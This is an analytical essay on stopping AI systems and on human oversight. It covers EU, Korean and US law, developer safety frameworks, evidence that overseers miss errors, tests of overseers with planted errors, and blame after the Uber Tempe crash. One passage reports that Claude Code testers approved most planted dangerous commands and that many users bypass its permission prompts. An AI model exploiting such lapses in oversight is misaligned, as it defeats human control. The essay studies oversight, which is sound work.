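European law already restricts decisions that no human takes. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. It has three exceptions:

- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person;
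- a law authorises the decision and lays down safeguards;
- the person has given explicit consent.

Where an organisation relies on a contract or on consent, the person can express her point of view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene.

Article 22 covers individual decisions. It may require the welfare agency to let a caseworker reconsider one claimant's suspension, but it does not require that anyone be able to shut down the fraud system.

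Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having a clerk sign each one and then saying that a human took it. Oversight must be meaningful rather than a token gesture, and the person responsible for it must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The Court of Justice of the EU ruled on a related case in December 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a negative assessment from SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. SCHUFA would not explain in detail how it had calculated her score. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers took the decisions. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in protection, because SCHUFA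 would not have taken a decision and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

The ruling makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by adding a human at the end of the process. But it concerned a score that one company passed to another, and the German court had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice did not say how much weaker the score's influence would have to be for Article 22 not to apply, or when a reviewer inside a single organisation, such as a caseworker at the agency, does enough to make the decision human.

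An inspector could test whether a human decision is nominal by measuring how often reviewers agree with the system, but would also need the system's error rate. Caseworkers who confirm 99% of flags might be signing without looking, or the flags might be very accurate. Since most of the agency's flags are wrong, caseworkers who confirmed nearly all of them would be making many mistakes.

The Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR in the same package as the AI Omnibus. According to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the GDPR changes were still under negotiation when the Omnibus took effect in July 2026.

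### South Korea and the United States

South Korea has two relevant laws. The older one, the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, lets the head of any central government agency request an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. Whoever receives the request must comply unless there is good cause not to. However, the government can only recommend that developers and service providers adopt an emergency shutdown function. An official might therefore make a valid request to a company that has no such function, and the Act does not specify whether lacking one is good cause for not complying.

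The newer Framework Act on AI, in force since January 2026, requires companies that provide high-impact AI to assign people to manage and oversee it. If an investigation finds that a company has broken its safety duties, the science minister can order it to stop or correct the violation. Perez observes that the Act adds no power to stop a running system, and that it mentions the older law's emergency shutdown only in a provision on funding research into how such a shutdown might work.

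The US Defense Department's rule on human control of weapons, Directive 3000.09, is older than most AI legislation. Its January 2023 version requires that weapons with autonomous functions allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop, so a commander may exercise that judgment when launching a weapon that then selects its own targets. If the weapon cannot complete an engagement within the time and area the commander intended, it must end the engagement or seek further input from its operator. Its controls must give trained operators clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions. Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use.

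California came close to requiring a shutdown capability for civilian AI in 2024, when the legislature passed SB 1047 but the governor vetoed it that September. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which it defined as halting the model's training, the model itself and all versions of it under the developer's control. Developers would also have had to state in advance when they would use this power and to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Later bills in California and Congress have proposed other powers to stop AI systems, but none has become law.

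### How common are binding requirements?

Perez examined forty AI governance instruments to see which contain a binding requirement to stop. He included national, regional and international instruments that mainly govern AI systems or services, along with technical standards and companies' own frameworks. He left out laws on existing activities that have begun to use AI, such as vehicle codes, and laws that prohibit particular outputs, such as certain deepfakes. The survey does not include the GDPR or Directive 3000.09, and he does not claim to have covered every jurisdiction.

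A law or policy counts here if it lets a public authority order a halt to an AI system, requires a private party to carry out a halt, or requires that the system be able to halt. Seven qualify: the AI Act, both Korean laws, Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, two Chinese measures, and California's AI Transparency Act.

Seven of the forty documents have some binding requirement to stop, but that proportion depends on which documents are counted. Thirteen are US state laws on companion chatbots, which all address much the same problem and include no duty to end a conversation. About a dozen others are principles, standards or voluntary commitments, which could hardly have contained a binding duty. Nearly half of the remaining fifteen or so have a binding requirement to stop.

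A better reason to call the law thin is that only three of these seven (the AI Act, Korea's older law and Vietnam's) provide a way to stop an AI system in operation. The others mostly restrict a service or someone's use of it. For example, California's law requires a company to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has removed the system's ability to label AI-generated content. The system keeps running for everyone else. One of the Chinese measures requires providers to stop generating and transmitting illegal content, which may not require stopping the system.

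Perez thinks Vietnam's law assigns responsibility more completely than any other national law in the survey. In a serious incident, the developer or provider must fix, temporarily suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, and state agencies can also require a suspension or recall when necessary. The AI Act, by contrast, does not give any public authority the power to use the stop button, although authorities can have a system withdrawn from the market.

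None of the seven fully sets out how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when the system may run again. Coordination matters most for agents. For example, stopping the invoice agent's model does not recall a transfer that the program has already sent to the bank. No instrument in the survey provides for a halt at several points at once, such as the model and the program. Only a 2026 Chinese measure on services that imitate human interaction partly covers what to preserve. It requires a provider that limits or stops its service because of a major security threat to store the relevant records. The AI Act requires a deployer that suspends a system to notify others, but it does not require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped.

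### Do developers commit themselves to more?

Developers could fill these gaps voluntarily, but Perez concludes that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI do not provide for halting a model that is already running. The provisions he cites mostly support this. Under Google DeepMind's framework, the company responds to unacceptable risk by withholding deployment, a decision it makes before the model is released. OpenAI commits to halting further development when a model reaches the highest risk threshold, until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic commits to delaying development and deployment in two of the three competitive situations its framework describes.

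Perez's table records that Anthropic also says it is ready to consider pausing "development and/or deployment". Pausing deployment would stop a model for customers who already use it, but none of the three frameworks commits its developer to halting a running model. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, a general policy from 2022, comes closer to such a commitment. It requires teams to describe how they would roll a system back or turn features off, and how long that would take to reach every user. If evidence shows that a system is unfit for its purpose, discontinuing it is one of three options.

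Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also made a commitment outside their own frameworks. In 2025 they signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, whose signatories undertake to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as necessary, if its systemic risks are not acceptable. The signatory decides what is acceptable, so this commitment has the same weakness as the deployer's duty in Article 26.

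A developer may be able to halt its models even if it has not committed to doing so. Anthropic withdrew two models from all customers in June 2026, following a government order, although its framework contained no procedure for withdrawing them. But with a commitment, outsiders would know in advance what should trigger a halt and could ask why none had occurred.

### What could a regulator test?

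The European duties fall on design, staffing and use, and they differ in how easily an inspector could check them.

| Duty | Falls on | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Provide a stop that ends in a safe state (Article 14) | Design: developer | Trigger the stop on a test copy; time it; see what happens to pending suspensions |
| Let overseers override or reverse an output (Article 14) | Design: developer | Have a caseworker reject a flag and check that the payment continues |
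| Assign people with competence, training, authority and support (Article 26) | Staffing: deployer | Check training records, written authority and caseloads; plant wrong flags among real ones |
| Monitor the system and suspend its use when it may present a risk (Article 26) | Use: deployer | Compare the dates of warnings in the logs with the date of suspension |
| Avoid decisions based solely on automated processing, unless an exception applies (GDPR, Article 22) | Use: the organisation that decides | Compare the reviewers' decisions with the scores and with the system's error rate |

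The design duties are the easiest to test, because an inspector can try the functions before anyone relies on the system. But the inspector needs a standard to test against. If the developer has not defined the system's safe state, the inspector can confirm that the system stops but not that it stops safely. The Omnibus lets the Commission's AI Office order companies to provide access to the systems it supervises and to explain them, which should make such tests possible.

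Staffing is harder to inspect. Training certificates and job descriptions can show that a caseworker has formal authority, but not that her manager would tolerate her using it. An inspector could learn more by planting wrong flags and measuring how often caseworkers catch them.

The duty to suspend use is the hardest to test in advance because it depends on what the deployer does when something goes wrong. A regulator can run a drill but will mostly have to reconstruct events afterwards. If the agency's system starts to fail in January and nobody complains until September, the agency may have lawfully deleted the January logs.

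## Do human overseers catch the errors they are there to catch?

Rules that require human oversight assume that an overseer will usually override a system when it is wrong and leave it alone when it is right. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) compared that assumption with research on how people use algorithms. He collected 41 documents on how humans should oversee government algorithms, mostly laws, bills and official guidance. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, fourteen stress that officials keep the discretion to disagree with the algorithm, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. The documents rarely cite evidence that people can perform this role, and Green concludes from the research that people mostly cannot.

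Green also argues that rules requiring human oversight legitimise bad systems. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, at sentencing. The court was worried about errors and bias in the scores, and relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld the sentence under appeal because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that the score is useless if it isn't allowed to change sentences, and that if it does change them, it brings in the errors that worried the court. On his account, the court met the objection to the software with a promise of human review that improved neither the software nor the sentences.

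This argument depends on the claim about performance, since a court could reasonably rely on judges who caught most of the errors. Green also doesn't show that governments would have rejected these systems if nobody had promised human review. His most suggestive example is Austria's employment service, which praised its algorithm as objective and precise but, when the public objected, called its output a mere "second opinion" for staff to review.

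### How overseers go wrong

Automation bias can lead an overseer to miss a problem because the system raised no alarm, or to follow a wrong output despite contrary evidence. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made such errors about 55% of the time, although they could have checked information that would have revealed the problem. According to Green, police officers in London using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they really were. He adds that automation bias persists after training and after explicit instructions to verify the output, so a legal duty to make overseers aware of it may achieve little by itself.

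Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject an algorithm's output even when it is more accurate than one's own judgement. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) discusses an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews. People working alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people who saw the AI's answer before making the final decision 69%. The last group would have done better to accept every answer the AI gave. They may have rejected correct answers without disliking algorithms, since Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are poor at a task are also poor at judging when to trust the AI.

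Overseers can also be systematically biased in which recommendations they reject. Green reports that judges in several parts of the United States often overrode an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

Overseers also become less attentive over a long or repetitive task. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid professional testers used Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs software, and had to approve its commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after answering 50 or more requests.

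The share of dangerous commands that testers caught fell from 17% to 5%, but the low starting rate is more worrying. Even testers who had barely begun missed five out of six, so shorter shifts would not have solved the problem. But the testers knew that nothing of their own was at stake, which may have made them more careless than they would be at work.

The evidence for loss of skill is weaker. *The oversight paradox* argues that overseers need expertise, which they keep through practice, but that the system now does the work they used to practise on. Its example is a lawyer who, after two years of reviewing contracts drafted by AI, may be worse at noticing what a draft has left out. This is plausible, but the lawyer is hypothetical and the article doesn't measure any loss of skill. An employer could measure it by having overseers decide some cases each year without seeing the system's output,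 then checking whether their accuracy falls.

### When does oversight reduce errors?

Human review can add more errors than it removes if the overseer overrides correct decisions. Suppose a licensing office uses a system to accept or refuse 10,000 applications, and the system gets 500 of them wrong. An overseer reviews every decision. She corrects 150 of the errors (30%) but also wrongly overrides 380 of the 9,500 correct decisions (4%). The office ends up with 730 errors instead of 500.

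In general, let *e* be the system's error rate, *c* the share of errors that the overseer catches, and *w* the share of correct outputs that she wrongly overrides. Oversight reduces the number of errors only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *w*.

For the licensing office, 0.05 × *c* must exceed 0.95 × 0.04, or 0.038, so the overseer must catch more than 76% of the errors. If she wrongly overrode only 2% of the correct decisions instead of 4%, she would need to catch more than 38%.

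The condition gets harder to meet as the system improves. If the office bought a system that erred in 1% of cases and the overseer still wrongly overrode 4% of correct decisions, she would add more errors than she removed, even if she caught every one the system made. A system that errs often is easier to improve on. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* (2026) found that 52.3% of the outputs of a commercial tool for assessing growths in the lung disagreed completely with radiologists' reports. If all those outputs were wrong, an overseer with a 4% wrongful override rate would need to catch only about 4% of the errors to break even.

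It also matters which outputs the overseer sees. At the welfare agency, 495 of the 575 claimants whom the system flags are honest. Caseworkers who review only the flags, and who are no better than the overseer at the licensing office, would clear about 149 honest claimants and mistakenly clear about 3 fraudulent ones. The same level of skill that does harm at the licensing office helps the agency a great deal, because its caseworkers review only flags, which are usually wrong. But they cannot catch the 20 fraudulent claimants whom the system never flagged.

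### The experimental record up to 2023

The hotel-review experiment is one of 106 whose results Vaccaro and colleagues combined in a meta-analysis. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023 and compared people alone, AI alone, and the two together. The meta-analysis reports effects in Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which allows comparison between studies that used different measures.

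People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64. But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. The average hides a large difference between two kinds of case:

| Which was better alone? | Effect of combining them, compared with the better one |
|---|---|
| The human | +0.46 |
| The AI | −0.54 |

Another experiment used the same set-up as the hotel-review one to test how well people and an AI identified birds in photographs. People alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. More than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis left the final decision to a human, much as approval and override do. Showing people an explanation of the output, or how confident the AI was, made no significant difference on average.

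When a system performs better than its overseer, the two together should be compared with the system alone, as in the break-even condition. The meta-analysis suggests that they usually do worse than the system alone. This is a problem for oversight laws since, as Green points out, governments often adopt algorithms precisely because they predict more accurately than officials do. Checking a better predictor's prediction may be harder than making one's own.

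These experiments are old by the standards of AI. *The oversight paradox* notes that human experts answer about 65% of the questions correctly on GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science, while the best model's score rose from 39% in late 2023 to about 94% in 2026. More overseers therefore probably now work with systems that outperform them, which is the situation where the meta-analysis found losses. But laboratory tasks may understate what a real overseer can add. A caseworker can phone a claimant to ask about an unexplained deposit, which makes her useful even if the system would score the file more accurately than she would.

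### The favourable evidence from radiology

Hospitals provide the best evidence that overseers can work well. In a study by researchers at the US hospital group Northwell Health, published in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*, software from the company Aidoc checked 32,501 scans over 18 months for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. Radiologists overrode the software in about 2% of cases and were right nearly nine times in ten, according to the World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment*.

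According to Respiratory Therapy, a trade magazine, the radiologists and the software agreed on 97.8% of the scans. Specialists in chest imaging reviewed the remaining cases and sided with the radiologists in 88.7% of them. The radiologists found 483 clots that the software had missed, or 15% of the confirmed total.

These figures imply that the radiologists were right in about 634 of roughly 715 disagreements and wrong in about 81. The hospitals made roughly 550 fewer errors than if they had followed the software alone. The radiologists passed the break-even test mainly because they hardly ever rejected a correct output. Their wrongful override rate was about 0.25%, compared with 4% at the imaginary licensing office. AuntMinnie's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight* reports earlier results from the same study, presented at a conference, in which the radiologists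 were right in 545 disagreements and the software in 163. On those figures, the radiologists prevented 382 more errors than they caused.

"Overrode" is a slightly misleading word here, though, because the software flagged suspicious scans for the radiologists, who interpreted the scans themselves, including those it had not flagged. They were using years of training to make a diagnosis, which is very different from glancing at a score and approving it. The study also provides little evidence about the radiologists' catch rate, because the specialists reviewed only the disagreements, so a clot that both the software and the radiologist missed would not appear in the results.

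A smaller study had a similar result. *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection* (2026) compared three ways of reading scans at three medical centres. The software alone made 43 errors, radiologists alone made 29, and radiologists using the software made 7. Most of the software's errors were false alarms (36 of 43), while most of the radiologists' were missed clots (17 of 29), so each could correct the other.

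Sometimes, though, the software is more accurate than the radiologists. In *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* (2023), a study of 3,316 patients, the radiologists' reports missed 60 of 717 clots and the software missed 23. The radiologists also raised 9 false alarms, compared with 2 for the software. A hospital with those figures could not assume that radiologists were usually right when they disagreed with the software.

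In the largest study, Zentefis (2026) tracked nearly 400 radiologists who read over 100,000 scans for pulmonary embolism while a hospital system introduced an AI tool. As they gained experience with the tool, the radiologists rejected fewer of the clots it reported, from 30% at first to 12% by the second year. Some rejected half of the reported clots, while others accepted nearly all. The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled over the study.

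The radiologists may have rejected fewer outputs because they had learned that the tool was usually right, or because they had stopped checking it carefully. The study found no change in patient mortality, which is somewhat reassuring, but mortality is probably too coarse a measure to reveal a modest increase in missed clots. To find out which explanation is right, a hospital would need specialists to review disagreements every year, as Northwell did, along with a sample of the scans on which the radiologists and the tool agreed.

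### What people do when an agent asks for approval

Programmers who use AI agents are probably the largest group of overseers whose behaviour anyone has measured. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. By June 2026, almost half of active users of its command-line version had also written rules that let some kinds of command run without approval, and most of these rules were broad enough to permit practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission requests altogether.

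Experience seems to move people from approving an agent's actions to watching them. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports, from an earlier Anthropic study, that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users do so more often. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), The Greek Courier's republication of the same study, reports that more experienced users also interrupt the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. The higher rate suggests that at least some experienced users are paying attention. But an interruption may only be a comment on the agent's style, so it isn't necessarily evidence that the user caught an error.

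An approval rate of 97% is similarly ambiguous, because most requests are for harmless commands. The test with 1,053 testers is more informative, since the researchers knew that the planted command was dangerous. They also gave the same commands to a separate AI classifier that blocks risky actions, and it stopped 937 of them, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers refused only 6 that it had allowed. In that test, adding human review to the classifier would have raised the catch rate by less than one percentage point.

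Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automatic check the default for many of its customers, so it had a commercial interest in the outcome. It also did not report how often the testers or the check refused safe commands in the experiment, which the break-even calculation requires. Anthropic separately compared real sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. People may choose manual approval for different tasks, so this comparison does not show that the check caused the difference.

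Even a poor catch rate can be worth having if the errors are serious enough. The break-even condition treats all errors as equally bad, but it is easy to add costs. If a missed error costs *H* and a wrongful override costs *L*, oversight is worthwhile, leaving aside the overseer's time, when

*e* × *c* × *H* > (1 − *e*) × *w* × *L*.

Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and a programmer catches 13.6% of those but needlessly refuses 3% of the safe ones. She refuses about 220 safe commands for each dangerous one she stops. That is still worthwhile if the dangerous command would have deleted a company's customer records and a needless refusal wastes only a minute, but probably not if the worst likely outcome is an hour of repairs. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

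People may also oversee agents better when they have fewer, larger decisions to make. Claude Code sometimes presents a plan before it starts work, and users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of requests for individual actions. Some of these users may just want the work done differently, but they seem to read the plans. The owner of the invoice agent could have a clerk approve a weekly list of payments instead of three hundred separate transfers. The clerk would need to see the suppliers and sums on one screen, because a request to "pay all outstanding invoices" would give her less information than the separate requests did.

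### What an effective overseer needs

The evidence shows that some overseers perform well, so a reasonable reply to Green is that policymakers should find out what those overseers have and require it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions. For a caseworker at the welfare agency, they would mean the following:

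- **Causal power.** She can make a real difference to the outcome. A button that cancels a suspension is not enough if her manager routinely reinstates it.
- **Epistemic access.** She knows enough about the claim, the system and her options to recognise a wrong flag and to see what would correct it.
- **Self-control.** She can choose what to do and then do it, which she can't if exhaustion or boredom has destroyed her attention.
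- **Fitting intentions.** She wants to prevent harm to claimants, and does not mainly want to finish the queue.

Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions are together sufficient for moral responsibility. When a deployer meets them, its overseers are therefore more useful, and it is also fairer to hold those overseers accountable. The fourth condition is there because a caseworker might be fully responsible for a wrongful suspension and still not care about it.

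The conditions help explain some of the results above. The radiologists had good epistemic access because they had long training and examined the scans themselves. The testers who approved dangerous commands had full causal power, since they could refuse any request, but were apparently not reading carefully. Both groups would have counted as adequate overseers under a law that guarantees only the power to override.

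Some measures help with one condition and damage another. Requiring caseworkers to write a report each time they override the system may make them think harder about each case, but it may also lead them to let doubtful flags stand to avoid the paperwork. Sterz and colleagues also warn against giving one person conflicting roles. A manager who must both fill a vacancy with the strongest candidate and check the recruitment software for unfairness may neglect the check when it would mean interviewing someone who looks weaker on paper.

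One remedy with some experimental support is asking people to decide before they see the system's answer. Green cites studies in which this improved the joint result of person and system, whereas explanations of the output often did not help and sometimes increased people's trust in wrong answers. Deciding first takes time, however, and a caseworker with 72 seconds per claim could not form an independent opinion. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a study based on workshops, recommends designing oversight as a job, with stimulating tasks, some autonomy, a chance to master the system, and a sense that the work matters.

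In an experiment on overseeing a drone, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to the drone's crash, than participants who had one. This finding is about how participants felt, not how many errors they caught, but overseers who believe their decisions make no difference have little reason to look closely.

How good an overseer must be also depends on her task. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding aims: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and working with it to achieve a better result than either could alone. An overseer who only processes claims by hand during a breakdown does not need to spot individual wrong flags. But if a regulator relies on an overseer to protect against wrongful suspensions, it should ask for evidence that she can detect them.

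### Testing overseers with planted errors

Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much knowledge or attention their proposed conditions require, since this depends on the context. A deployer can measure an overseer's performance by planting known errors among her ordinary cases and counting how many she catches.

Suppose the licensing office plants 14 wrong decisions and the overseer catches all of them. If her true catch rate were 80%, the chance of catching all 14 would be 0.8 to the power of 14, or about 4.4%. Since that is below 5%, the office can say with 95% confidence that her catch rate for errors of this kind is above 80%, and therefore above the 76% it needs. Catching 13 out of 13 would not be quite enough, because the chance of that would be about 5.5%. If she misses one planted error, she has to catch 21 out of 22 to show the same thing.

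She could also have passed by rejecting every decision, so the office has to test her on decisions it knows to be correct. If she reviews 74 of them and overrides none, the office can say with 95% confidence that she overrides fewer than 4% of correct decisions. Green would go further and require government agencies to publish evidence that their overseers are effective, and to obtain public approval, before they adopt an algorithm.

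Planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones. People who plant errors usually know what is wrong with them and tend to choose ones that a careful person would notice. The overseer may also be more careful if she knows about the test, or if planted errors are frequent enough that she expects them. The office could plant an error in only one of every 200 cases, but an overseer who reviews 400 cases a day would then need seven days to see all 14 planted errors. Spreading the test out also covers the hours when she is tired. If Anthropic had tested the Claude Code testers only at the start of a session, it would have measured a catch rate of about 17% and missed the later fall to about 5%.

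A tester also cannot plant an error that nobody has thought of, although unforeseen errors are one of the main reasons for having a human overseer. To find those, the office would have to have experts decide a random sample of finished cases again, including cases in which the overseer agreed with the system, without seeing the system's or the overseer's answer. This is expensive because, if the system errs in 5% of cases, the experts would have to decide about 280 cases to find 14 real errors.

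## Who is blamed when the overseer could not have prevented the harm?

An overseer who misses a planted error may get more training or a smaller caseload, but one who misses a real error may lose her job or face a criminal charge, even if hardly anyone could have done better. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this pattern after the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure over which she had limited control, and this protects the technology's reputation. Elish also calls such operators "liability sponges" because they absorb responsibility that might otherwise reach designers, managers or regulators.

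### Pilots and autopilots

The idea grew out of research on aviation. Elish and Hwang (2015) studied the history of autopilots in *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* and found that people kept holding pilots responsible even as automation took over more of the flying. A US federal rule makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the operation of the aircraft. According to Elish, the rule has stayed the same for decades, and courts have consistently upheld it.

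The way regulators certify autopilots has a similar effect. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot then fails to cope, the autopilot has still met its standard, so anyone looking for a fault will find only the pilot's failure.

Elish's main example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft switched to a mode without its usual protection against stalling. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, although the remedy for a stall is to push it down. The stall warning then became misleading, because the computer treated its readings as invalid at very steep angles and turned the warning off. Whenever a pilot began to correct the angle, the warning came back. Airbus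 already knew that these sensors could ice over and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this aircraft. French investigators described several causes, while American news reports concentrated on the pilots.

Elish accepts that the pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover from the stall. But she argues that years of monitoring highly automated aircraft had given the junior pilots little practice at flying by hand, and that the people who arranged their work this way received much less attention than the pilots did.

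She contrasts this crash with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The machine's display indicated that it had not delivered a dose when it had. The technicians could learn of the fault only from patients who felt pain, and the blame went to the manufacturer. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the operators knew that something was wrong but had no direct indicator of the cooling water level. They shut off pumps that the reactor needed, and newspapers blamed human error. If these cases are typical, an overseer with some information may be more exposed to blame than one with none. Giving overseers a screen and a stop button could therefore make their position worse if the screen doesn't show them enough to use the button well.

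Elish's evidence is a handful of well-known accidents and mostly American press coverage of them. This evidence shows that moral crumple zones occur, but not how common they are. She writes about public blame rather than legal liability.

### What a developer gains from a powerless overseer

Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can give people the responsibility for preventing harm without the means to do so. A developer may cause this by accident, but can also benefit from it.

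Suppose the developer of the benefit-fraud system expects to pay €1 million a year in claims over wrongful suspensions. It adds a contract clause requiring the agency to have a caseworker review every flag. The caseworkers have 72 seconds per benefit claim and prevent only 5% of the harm, which leaves €950,000 to pay. But the developer can now argue that the agency's staff should have caught the errors. It shifts 40% of the remaining amount to the agency this way and pays €570,000 itself.

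The developer could also halve the number of wrongful suspensions by spending €300,000 a year to improve the model. If it had to pay all the remaining claims, the improvement would save it €475,000 and be worthwhile. With the review clause in place, the improvement saves it only €285,000, which is less than it costs. These numbers are invented to illustrate the problem, but in general, an overseer who absorbs liability without preventing much harm makes it less profitable to fix the system.

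The incentive is weaker inside a single organisation. Employers generally have to pay for harm that their employees negligently cause at work, so the agency could not pass much of the cost on to a caseworker. It could still let her take the blame in public, or dismiss her and tell a parliamentary committee that it had dealt with the problem.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. Within days, as Elish recounts, the local police chief said that Uber "would likely not be at fault" and that he would not rule out charges against the employee.

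The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) said in its final report, published in November 2019, that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour (20 metres per second), so she was roughly 110 metres away when it detected her. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs just under 60 metres to stop from that speed. Someone who recognised the danger about three seconds before the impact could therefore have avoided it.

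The driver was looking down for most of those 5.6 seconds and looked up a second or less before the impact, too late to brake. The NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her throughout the trip. Police found that the phone had been streaming a television programme. Her lawyers said that she was only listening to the programme and was looking at a work device. Her job required some looking down, since Uber expected its operators to monitor a dashboard screen and tag events for later review.

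Uber had made several decisions that left the car more dependent on her:

- Its software was not designed to expect pedestrians outside a crossing. It kept changing its classification of Herzberg, and each time it discarded the record of her movement that it needed to predict her path.
- When the software recognised that a collision was imminent, it waited one second before acting. Uber had added this delay to avoid braking for false alarms. The software alerted the driver only 0.2 seconds before the impact.
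- Uber had disabled the emergency braking that the manufacturer, Volvo, had built into the car, whenever its own software was driving. In Volvo's later simulations, that braking prevented the collision in 17 of 20 runs.
- A second employee used to ride in each car. Uber had removed that person some months earlier, and its managers rarely looked at the recordings that would have shown them what the remaining operators were doing.

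The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of operators as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

Only the driver faced criminal charges. In March 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted the driver for negligent homicide in 2020, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash, on undisclosed terms.

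The argument for holding overseers accountable depends on the premise that a person who can stop a running system controls what it does. That was only partly true in Tempe. The driver had a brake pedal, a duty to watch the road and, according to the NTSB's findings, probably enough time to avoid the crash if she had been attentive, so she meets most of the conditions for responsibility. But whether a moment's inattention would kill someone depended largely on the delay, the disabled brakes and the missing colleague, none of which she controlled. If she had spent the same five seconds reading the diagnostic screen, as her job required, Herzberg would probably still have died, and few people would think the driver deserved a conviction.

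The case therefore fits the idea of a moral crumple zone less well than Elish could have known, since she had only the NTSB's preliminary report when she wrote. The unfairness lies mainly in how the authorities divided the blame. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in its cars and let Volvo's emergency braking work alongside its own software, so it evidently could have done both before.

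### The case for blaming the overseer

Someone who accepts a job watching for danger and then looks at her phone has done something wrong, whatever her employer did. If the law excused overseers whenever a company had also been careless, it would excuse nearly all of them, because an investigator can usually find a management failure behind an accident. Excusing them might also lead to more deaths, because a company cannot watch its overseers every minute, and knowing they could face personal consequences gives them a reason to pay attention when nobody is checking.

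This is a good objection to removing personal liability altogether. But the threat of punishment works best on things people choose to do, such as taking out a phone. It probably does much less to prevent the loss of attention during long, uneventful monitoring. Punishment can also make oversight worse if it falls on only one kind of mistake. A caseworker who expects to be punished for clearing a fraudster, but not for failing to clear an honest claimant, has a strong reason to leave the system's flags in place.

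An overseer who reports a danger has done much of what she can, and responsibility should pass to whoever decides how to respond. Relatives of the victims of a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, are among those suing OpenAI because it did not warn the police about the attacker. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that two employees reviewed the attacker's ChatGPT account, considered the threat credible and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI says the case did not meet its threshold for notifying police. If the plaintiffs' account is right, it would make no sense to blame the two reviewers.

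Executives can also face personal liability. In a separate lawsuit over harms it attributes to ChatGPT, the Florida Attorney General's Office is trying to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. His liability may be difficult to prove, but unlike a safety driver, a chief executive can change how a company tests and monitors its systems.

### Placing liability where control lies

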